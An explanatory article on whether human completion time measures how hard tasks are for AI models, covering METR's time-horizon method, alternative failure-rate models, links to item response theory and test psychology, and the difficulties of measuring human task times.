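# Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty outside software engineering

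## How does human completion time become a measure of difficulty?

Human completion time is the time a person with the relevant skill takes to finish a task successfully, without help from AI. Since 2025, researchers have used it to measure AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where "length" means the time a person needs, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about a 50% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

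The practice comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which developed it mostly on software tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart of time horizons against release dates to Moore's law, and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

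Using human completion time to measure AI difficulty depends on a link between the two. AI difficulty here means how likely AI models are to fail a task. The link is strong in software, but it is less obvious that it should hold in mathematics, writing, design or office work, where a task that takes a day could be bookkeeping that needs almost no thought or the search for a single mathematical idea.

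An ordinary benchmark gives the percentage of questions a model answered correctly, but it is hard to know what a score of 62% means in practice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, add that benchmark builders often choose questions because current models fail them. Models then master each benchmark so quickly, they write, that no single one can compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. Measuring difficulty in hours of human work gives a unit that everybody understands and a scale with no upper limit.

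### From timed tasks to a success curve

The method starts with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a rule for telling success from failure. People with the right background attempt the tasks while being timed, and the researchers take the geometric mean of the successful times to get one human time per task. AI models then attempt the same tasks. Each model gets several runs at each task, because it can pass on one run and fail on the next.

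A success curve summarizes one model's passes and failures by plotting its chance of success against human completion time. METR uses a logistic curve, a smooth S shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The curve is easiest to work with in log-odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2) and a success rate of 50% means odds of 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at a 50% success rate, about +1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. They can take any value, so a straight line in log-odds never predicts a success rate above 100% or below zero.

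The whole method then fits in one line:

log-odds of success = slope × (log₂ of the horizon − log₂ of the human time)

Because the logarithm is to base 2, the bracket gives the number of times a task's human time must double to reach the horizon. When the human time equals the horizon, the bracket and the log-odds are both zero, so the model succeeds half the time. This horizon is therefore called the 50% time horizon. The slope is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles.

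For a model with a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 2 hours, a one-hour task is one doubling shorter than the horizon. The log-odds of success are therefore 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or about a 65% chance of success. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 and the chance of success is about 23%.

| Human time | Log-odds | Odds | Chance of success |
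|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 1.39 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |

The first row is the model's 80% time horizon, which METR often reports next to the 50% one. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in 2025, so the example is realistic. (METR's own slopes use natural logarithms; multiplying them by 0.693 gives slopes per doubling.) If a model had the same 50% horizon but a slope of only 0.1, its chance of success would be 52% on one-hour tasks and 45% on eight-hour tasks, and human time would barely help predict which tasks it can do.

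For each model, METR chooses the horizon and slope that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. Because the curve has only these two adjustable values, better results on easy tasks can lower the 50% horizon. In a March 2026 note on the choices behind the fit, METR (2026) changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. METR also compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted them best.

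### The software result

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six were small steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take from one minute to about 30 hours. A task of about an hour might be writing a script that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. People made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Thirteen AI models released between 2019 and 2025 then made about eight runs at each task.

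Human time predicted the models' success well. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of human time and success averaged over all the models, with human time accounting for 83% of the variation. They point out that the results of any two models correlated less closely with each other, at 0.73 on average. This comparison somewhat favours human time, because averaging over many models reduces the effect of each model's peculiarities. The range of the tasks also matters, because almost any sensible measure of size would separate choosing a file name from a day of specialised programming.

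Human completion time predicts an AI model's success less well among tasks of similar length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of ongoing measurements, reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for a GPT-5 agent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot.

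Something other than human time makes some of those tasks harder than others, and it affects different models in partly similar ways. Kwa and colleagues subtracted the success that human time would predict, and what remained still correlated at 0.40 between models. Part of the reason seems to be what they call messiness, which includes vague instructions, unclear feedback and a need to coordinate in real time. They scored the longer tasks on 16 such features, and each extra point lowered mean success by roughly 8% among tasks with equal human time.

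Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that first paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Only 31 tasks in the enlarged suite took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

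On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from its evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An increase from 59 minutes to 40 hours is a little more than five doublings, though the tasks behind the two figures differ. The 2025 paper had extrapolated its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer pace, starting from a work week in November 2026, models would reach that horizon around the middle of 2027.

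According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's digest of MIT Technology Review reporting, the update adds much longer tasks, whose human completion times are estimates, and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgment.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis leaves open the possibility that METR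 gave its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the error would grow with task difficulty and could distort the trend itself.

### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon means that a model can replace two hours of human labour, half the time. The most common mistake is to think it means the model can work alone for two hours, and one of the original paper's main authors corrects this first in a January 2026 note for METR (METR, 2026). Models usually finish much faster than people do.

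Some tasks below the horizon still cannot be handed over to a model. Half the attempts at the horizon fail, and according to the note, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at such levels. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each band of human time, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to fall short of 99% at every length. Doubling a horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI takes over, because the remaining failures may take more human labour to fix.

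The figures are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author admits to having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times start with no background on them, so METR advises readers to picture a new hire or freelance contractor doing the work rather than an employee who already knows the project. A task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

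The broadest warning in the January note is that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and that for some sets of tasks the method may not apply at all. The note's example comes from software itself. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success at it, although price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours. The author writes, "I still don't know why this is."

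### Item response theory and the straight line

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods that developed in educational testing. It estimates every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together, using only a table of who answered which question correctly, so nobody has to decide beforehand which questions are hard. Questions that only strong students solve get high difficulty estimates, and solving them raises a student's estimated ability. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer depend only on ability minus difficulty. The resulting scale has no units. An ability of 1.7 means nothing by itself, because all the numbers can be shifted and stretched together without changing any prediction.

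The same statistics that estimate the difficulty of questions from students' answers can estimate a latent difficulty for each task from which AI models solve it, without using human time. The time horizon is a special case that uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty instead of estimating it. A model's ability can then be expressed in hours, as the human time at which its chance of success is one half. Nguyen and Fithian call this anchoring, and point to an older example in the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to an outside scale in a similar way.

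Anchoring relies on the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two must add as much difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian divide this assumption into two testable properties, predictiveness and comparability. Predictiveness is how well human time forecasts AI success within a set of tasks. Suppose one model has a horizon of ten minutes and another a horizon of ten hours, but the second is only slightly more successful on both ten-minute and ten-hour tasks. Human time then predicts little over that range, and the sixtyfold increase in horizon reflects only a small gain in ability. Comparability is whether the same multiple of human time means the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale.

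They tested predictiveness and comparability on METR's 228 tasks, using the results of 26 AI models to estimate each task's latent difficulty and plotting it against human time. Predictiveness was strong across the whole suite. Comparability was weaker, because difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. They see no reason in principle why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow the same trend.

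Tasks may still have an order of difficulty even when human completion time is a poor predictor. Models may agree closely on which tasks are hard, and Nguyen and Fithian remark that in that case the right predictor may not have been found.

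## Why would longer tasks be harder for an AI?

The usual argument treats a task as a chain of steps. It has three premises:

1. A task that takes a person longer contains more steps.
2. An AI model has some chance of failing at each step.
3. A failure at any step ruins the whole task.

If all three hold, success must become less likely as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI on occupational tasks, calls this kind of exponential decay a prominent view of how language models behave.

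### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the argument into a formula. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. If q is its chance of getting through one minute, its chance of getting through T minutes is q multiplied by itself T times, or q^T. At some length h this chance has fallen to one half, so q^h = 0.5 and q = 0.5^(1/h). Putting that value of q back into q^T gives

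success = 0.5^(human time / half-life)

"Half-life" is another name for the model's 50% time horizon. The term comes from radioactive decay, where an atom has the same chance of decaying at every moment.

A model with a half-life of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task. A four-hour task is two half-lives long, so the chance of success is 0.5² = 25%, and for an eight-hour task it is about 6%. Doubling the length of a task always squares the chance of success, which explains why a model that can do a day's work might not manage two days' work. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is divided into six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps.

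The formula has only one adjustable value, so a model's half-life fixes its success rate at every task length. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. In METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord's curves fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own logistic curves, although this was not a formal statistical comparison.

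Nine months later, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had added a second adjustable value, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success = 0.5^((human time / horizon)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table compares three curves for a model with a two-hour horizon, including the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling.

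| Human time | Half-life formula | With k = 0.6 | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |

The last two columns are close, and Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted only slightly better. The curves differ more at the extremes, where Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that the logistic curve gives. Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right.

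### Random slips or missing abilities

A k below 1 could mean that a model becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, but a success curve cannot establish this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose a model's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks in a suite and 8 hours on the other half. It will succeed on 58% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 58% at one hour would give only about 1% at eight hours. The combined curve is much flatter because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, even though the failure rate never changes within any task.

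Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, since both require getting through two hours of work. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In METR's data, however, Zhao finds that a typical leading model is about as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a task of only 80 to 86 minutes, so a model that has succeeded at a task once is more likely to succeed again than a constant rate allows. Zhao also cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

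Zhao finds no evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results suggest that it rises, though this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the January 2026 data, this result disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on. Even where the result holds, it could mean either that errors compound within a task or that difficulty grows faster than human completion time. Distinguishing between these explanations would require experiments on the same task cut to several lengths.

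The agreement between runs is evidence against the simplest version of the second premise, in which a model makes mistakes at random. The same half-life curve would also appear if each minute of work had a small chance of requiring something the model cannot do at all. Longer tasks would be more likely to include such a requirement, so the success rate across many tasks would still halve each time task length increased by one half-life. But every run at a given task would end the same way, so trying again would not help. Real failures are probably a mix of random mistakes and things the model cannot do.

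### Counting coupled steps

The half-life formula assumes that twice the human time means twice as many steps. Mertens and colleagues replace this assumption with a more flexible one. They count only coupled steps, meaning the steps in a dependent sequence that all have to go right, and let their number grow as a power of human time:

coupled steps = N₀ × time^γ

N₀ is the number of coupled steps in a task that takes one unit of time. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly that number grows as tasks get longer. If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many coupled steps. If γ is 0.5, it has about three times as many, and if γ is 0, it has the same number.

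The other half of the derivation concerns how many coupled steps a model completes before its first fatal mistake. This varies from one attempt to another, and Mertens and colleagues assume that its logarithm follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. Call the centre of that distribution μ and its spread σ (sigma). The model succeeds if it can complete at least as many steps as the task has, and the chance of that is

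log-odds of success = (μ − log₁₀ N₀ − γ × log₁₀ time) / σ

The log-odds are linear in the logarithm of human time, as in METR's method, but here γ and σ explain the slope. The log-odds fall by γ/σ for each tenfold increase in human time. Dividing by 3.32, the number of doublings in a tenfold increase, gives the slope per doubling. If γ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the log-odds fall by 2 per tenfold increase, or 0.6 per doubling, the slope used in the table above.

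A γ near zero means that longer tasks contain more work, but their chains of dependent steps are hardly any longer. A weekly report on 50 shops may take ten times as long to write as a report on five, but if each shop has its own paragraph, no paragraph depends on more steps than in the shorter report. Human completion time would then be almost useless for predicting whether a model will succeed.

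A success curve determines only the ratio of γ to σ. A flat curve could come from a small γ, or from a σ so large that doubling the number of steps makes little difference. On occupational tasks, Mertens and colleagues measured a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase, or 0.08 per doubling. If γ were 1 there, σ would have to be 3.7. The model would then complete more than 10,000 times its typical number of steps in a quarter of attempts, and less than a ten-thousandth of that number in another quarter. A γ well below 1 is more plausible, although random error in the human times could also have flattened the curve. Mertens and colleagues offer the derivation as one possible explanation and do not rely on it for their results.

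### Where the premises fail

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes a hundred single-digit multiplications and a long column of additions. A calculator also performs many operations, but the chance that any of them goes wrong is practically zero, so longer numbers do not make it less reliable. The premise that each step carries a risk does not hold here. An AI model with access to a calculator skips most of those steps, because it only has to copy two numbers in and one number out. Ord mentions rote mathematics as work that takes people a very long time but that AI does quickly, and accepts that human time cannot account for everything that is hard for AI.

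Translating 100 pages takes about ten times as long as translating 10, and there are ten times as many places to make a mistake. Whether this makes the longer job harder depends on whether one mistake ruins it. Suppose a model translates each page acceptably 99% of the time, independently of the others. If a client rejects any document with a bad page, the model passes 90% of the time on 10 pages and 37% of the time on 100. If the client accepts a document when at least 95% of the pages are good, the model still passes 90% of the time on 10 pages, since even one bad page in ten is too many. On 100 pages it can afford five bad pages and passes more than 99.9% of the time. The longer translation is now the safer one. (Real translations have some coupling, because names and technical terms should stay the same throughout.)

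Proofreading a set of unrelated paragraphs has a γ of zero. A longer set has more steps, but the chain of steps within each paragraph stays the same length, so the first premise fails for the steps that matter. METR would not count this as a long task, since it is not one coherent piece of work. If a publisher insisted on a book with no typos, the steps would form one long chain again, since a single missed error would fail the whole task.

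Finding one clever idea may take a person a week, even when the finished solution takes ten minutes to write down. Most of that week goes to failed attempts, so its length is a poor guide to the number of steps in the solution. A model may see the idea early and skip nearly all of the search, or never see it and fail however reliable it is at routine steps. So the first premise fails here too, which could matter a great deal for mathematical proofs. Short tasks can also contain one step that is hard for AI. Ord notes that AI still fails at some simple spatial reasoning that takes people very little time, and questions about short videos can be hard in the same way.

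If a model can notice and repair its errors, a failed step need not ruin a long task. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors will complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it fixed none. Longer tasks are still harder, but the half-life is about ten times as long. People also succeed at long tasks more often than the half-life formula predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but warns that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

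METR's software tasks come fairly close to satisfying all three premises. The parts of a program have to work together, and an automatic test will often reject the whole program for a fault in one part. A market report with a weak paragraph is usually still usable. The serial-steps argument is therefore a reason to expect AI success to fall steeply with task length in software and more gradually in much other professional work.

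### Time and difficulty in test psychology

Psychologists who study tests have long treated the time a question takes and its difficulty as separate quantities. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, gives the example of two sums, 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. The second takes longer, but anyone who can add three-digit numbers will have little trouble adding the two-digit ones. Van der Linden uses "time intensity" for the amount of work in a question and "difficulty" for how much the question challenges a person's ability. Every operation adds to the time, but the difficulty of a sum like this depends mainly on its hardest operation.

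The standard way to analyse the two together comes from van der Linden (2007), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. It has one equation for time and another for success. In the 2009 version they are

ln(time) = β − τ + random variation

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) × logistic(a × (θ − b))

In the first equation, β is the question's time intensity and τ is the person's speed. In the second, θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The value a sets how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and "logistic" is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Neither time nor β appears in the second equation.

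A second level of the framework connects the two equations. It models the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population in which β, the time a question takes, and b, its difficulty, may be correlated. Researchers estimate that correlation from each test's data to find out whether its longer questions are harder. METR's success curve uses β in place of b without estimating the correlation.

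Van der Linden lists four estimates of the correlation between a question's time intensity and its difficulty. The correlation was 0.65 for an arithmetic test used by the US armed forces, 0.51 for a test of Dutch as a foreign language, and 0.30 for the American accountancy exam. For the quantitative part of the GMAT, a business school admission test, it was −0.33, so the harder questions tended to take less time. Questions that take longer are usually harder, but the relation is moderate and can reverse. Even a correlation of 0.65 means that time intensity accounts for only 42% of the variation in difficulty, about half the share that Kwa and colleagues found for human time in software. Part of the gap must arise because test questions vary much less in length than the software tasks. These estimates also measure difficulty for people, and difficulty for an AI model could be more or less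 closely related to human time.

Other research has examined whether people who spend longer on the same question do better on it. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) analysed the answers of 1,020 adults in Germany to 49 reading tasks and 18 computer-based problem-solving tasks. One problem-solving task was to go through a page of search results and bookmark the job sites that required neither registration nor a fee. People who took longer were less likely to be right on the reading tasks but more likely to be right on the problem-solving tasks. The coefficients for the effect of the logarithm of time on the log-odds of success were −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving.

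Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how far practice can make a task automatic. Fluent readers are both quick and accurate, so a slow answer often means the reader is struggling. Solving an unfamiliar problem takes deliberate planning, and people who hurry miss things. In both fields, the coefficient was more positive for harder tasks and for less skilled people. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015) describe a similar spread in earlier research, where slower people did better at reasoning, about the same at arithmetic and worse at basic computer skills.

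These results compare different people on the same task, so they cannot show that long tasks are harder than short ones. But they matter for measuring human time, because someone who takes longer may be struggling or being careful.

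## How is human time measured, and how far can it be trusted?

The most direct method is to pay people to do a task and time them. METR hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The contractors work in the same computer environment as the AI models, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others on the same task.

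Even so, the times vary widely. In its March 2026 note, METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so a one-hour task will usually take someone between 20 minutes and 3 hours. If four successful attempts are averaged, 80% of the averages should fall within a factor of about 1.6. However, extreme times are more common than this calculation assumes. Korenblit, a data science student who reanalysed METR's timings in a forum comment, found that a few attempts take far longer than a bell-shaped curve of log times would predict. One such attempt can distort an average of three or four.

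Some of the recorded time has little to do with the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On single-step tasks that take a few seconds, such a delay would make up most of the measured time, so METR's own staff did them in a separate app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The machine-learning research problems have no measured completion time. Everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR counts each problem as an eight-hour task.

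### Cheaper ways to get a time

Timing people is expensive. For *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 110 tasks in which an AI model has to research a topic on the web and turn the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They estimate that the tasks take people over two hours on average, but they did not test this with independent people under controlled conditions, because even one person per task would have cost about $5,000 in labour. Many benchmark builders face the same problem, so researchers who want human times for those benchmarks have to get them another way.

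Researchers can measure human time from a log of what somebody did on a computer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* takes human times for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, from recorded traces, and a document's edit history could be used the same way. A log accurately records when each action happened, but a 20-minute gap could be either hard thinking or a lunch break. Researchers have to decide how long a pause still counts as work, and different rules give different times.

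Timing recorded demonstrations avoids most of the pauses. METR did this for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. The resulting times may be too short, because a person demonstrating a task may already have worked out how to do it. METR also lengthened every OSWorld time by 38% because people succeeded at only 72% of the tasks, but this applies the same correction to easy and hard tasks.

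Surveys can cover a much wider range of work by asking workers how long their tasks take. Mertens and colleagues' study of occupational tasks relies on such estimates. A worker who remembers that a report takes a morning may be counting interruptions and forgetting the corrections that came back a week later. Researchers can't tell how large these errors are without a timed sample for comparison.

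Experts can also guess how long a task would take somebody else. METR uses such guesses when nobody has attempted a task or nobody has succeeded at it. Nguyen and Fithian report that this applies to 29% of its 228 tasks. For tasks with both a guess and successful timed attempts, METR found that 80% of guesses were within a factor of four of the measured time. Korenblit cites a slightly worse figure, about 60% within a factor of three. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that guesses are more common for the longest tasks. Those tasks matter most for the horizons of the best models.

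Outside software, a guess may be based on one person's experience. In its comparison across domains, METR gave the easy, medium and hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on roughly how long one of its researchers had taken on similar problems while practising for job interviews. For a benchmark of school competition mathematics, the same researcher attempted 28 questions, got 24 right, and used those times.

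### Times estimated by a language model

A language model can estimate human times for millions of tasks at almost no cost. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used one in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) to study requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding and office-work agent, without any researcher reading the messages. According to the model's estimates, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between January and June 2026.

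The model's estimates correlate at 0.65 with the fastest human solve times on Codeforces, a programming contest website, so they account for about 42% of the variation in those times. This makes the estimates useful, but it doesn't show that they are right on average. If the model overestimated every time by a factor of ten, the correlation would be the same, but far too many requests would be counted as longer than eight hours. The fastest solver in a contest is also an odd substitute for an experienced professional, and contest problems are much more clearly stated than most office work.

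These estimates are also a problem for testing whether human time predicts AI difficulty, because a language model might judge a task's length partly by how hard the task looks. The estimated time would then already include a judgment of difficulty, so a strong correlation with AI success would be weaker evidence about human time than it seems.

### Whose time counts

Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a piece of METR's software, using real problems that METR staff had needed to fix. Four of the problems have completion times for both groups.

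| Problem | Maintainer | Outside contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| B | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| C | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |
| D | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 |

The contractors were skilled but didn't know the code. The contractor's solution to problem D still needed changes before METR could have used it, so the true ratio for that problem is probably higher than 6.

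On all four problems, whether the fix was small or larger, the contractors needed between one and one and a half hours more than the maintainers. Lack of context seems to have added a roughly fixed amount of time rather than slowing the contractors throughout. This pattern makes sense, though four problems are a very small sample. As a result, problem D took a maintainer four times as long as the others but took a contractor only about 1.4 times as long. A researcher who timed only contractors would conclude that the four problems were nearly the same size.

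Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models on problems from this software. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. This is why METR compares a model to a new hire or freelancer. If outsiders take ten times as long as insiders, a two-hour horizon in outsiders' time is 12 minutes in insiders' time.

Whether the person being timed already has the context matters more in professions where knowing the particular case is most of the skill. A family doctor who has seen a patient for ten years may need five minutes to decide that a new symptom is worrying. Another doctor, equally well trained, might first have to spend an hour on the patient's file. The hour measures how long it takes to acquire the context, and the five minutes measure how long it takes to use it. Both are valid measures, but they can rank the same cases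 differently, and an AI model's success may depend mostly on whether it has the file.

Benchmarks differ in whether their human times assume familiarity with the material. The human times for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software, are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates fell furthest below their contractors' times on the easiest tasks, as would be expected if people new to the code needed a fixed amount of time to learn it. Because the estimates make the easiest tasks look too short, weaker models get horizons that are too low and progress looks too fast. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days in 2024, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks.

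The reference person's skill and tools also differ. METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the human times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI. It points out that METR let people use AI on the machine-learning research problems, and suggests that this would lower the horizons by shortening human times. The time on those problems was fixed at eight hours, though, so AI help probably lowered the horizons by raising the scores people reached, which set the standard a model has to meet.

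### People who fail

In the 2025 paper, 286 of 454 attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded. METR calculates human time from the successes alone, which can make a hard task look short. Suppose ten people look for a fault in a program. Two happen to have seen a similar fault before and fix it in 20 minutes. The other eight search for three hours and give up. The average successful time is 20 minutes, which leaves out the 24 hours of failed searching.

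Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts because some failures are weak evidence of how hard a task is for an AI model. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored. METR's payments also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. But people often failed more than half of their attempts on the longest tasks, and Kwa and colleagues accept that the human times for those tasks may be too low.

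In its comparison across domains, METR corrects for this in some fields by dividing human time by the human success rate:

adjusted time = time per attempt / success rate

The adjusted time is the total time people would spend if they tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded. If a task takes 12 minutes and 10% of people succeed, it takes ten people on average to get one success, so the adjusted time is 120 minutes.

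This assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. At a 10% success rate, there are on average nine failures before the first success. If the successful attempt takes 12 minutes and each person who fails gives up after 3 minutes, the total is 12 + 9 × 3 = 39 minutes. If they keep trying for an hour, it is 12 + 9 × 60 = 552 minutes. The total can therefore vary widely with how long people try before giving up, even when the success rate and the time for a successful attempt stay the same.

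The larger problem is that the adjusted time also reflects how often people fail. A routine form that everybody completes in two hours and a puzzle that one person in ten solves in 12 minutes both count as two-hour tasks. The effect is large in METR's treatment of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions in three hours. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and estimated that a strong competitor would get the first question right 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. After the correction, the last question counts as 49 times as long as the first, and most of that difference comes from the failure rates.

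Adjusted times may well better predict which questions an AI model gets wrong, since the questions people get wrong are often ones that models get wrong too. But that accuracy would partly reflect the link between human difficulty and AI difficulty, so it would be weaker evidence that longer tasks are harder. METR adjusted the times for the AIME, OSWorld and school competition mathematics but not for its software tasks, so the software horizons may be too low in comparison.

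ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis estimates how much failed human attempts affect horizon estimates in software. METR's fit treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, the small number of attempts at each task, and the tasks where METR had only a guess at the human time. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. An increase of that size would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to between 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes.

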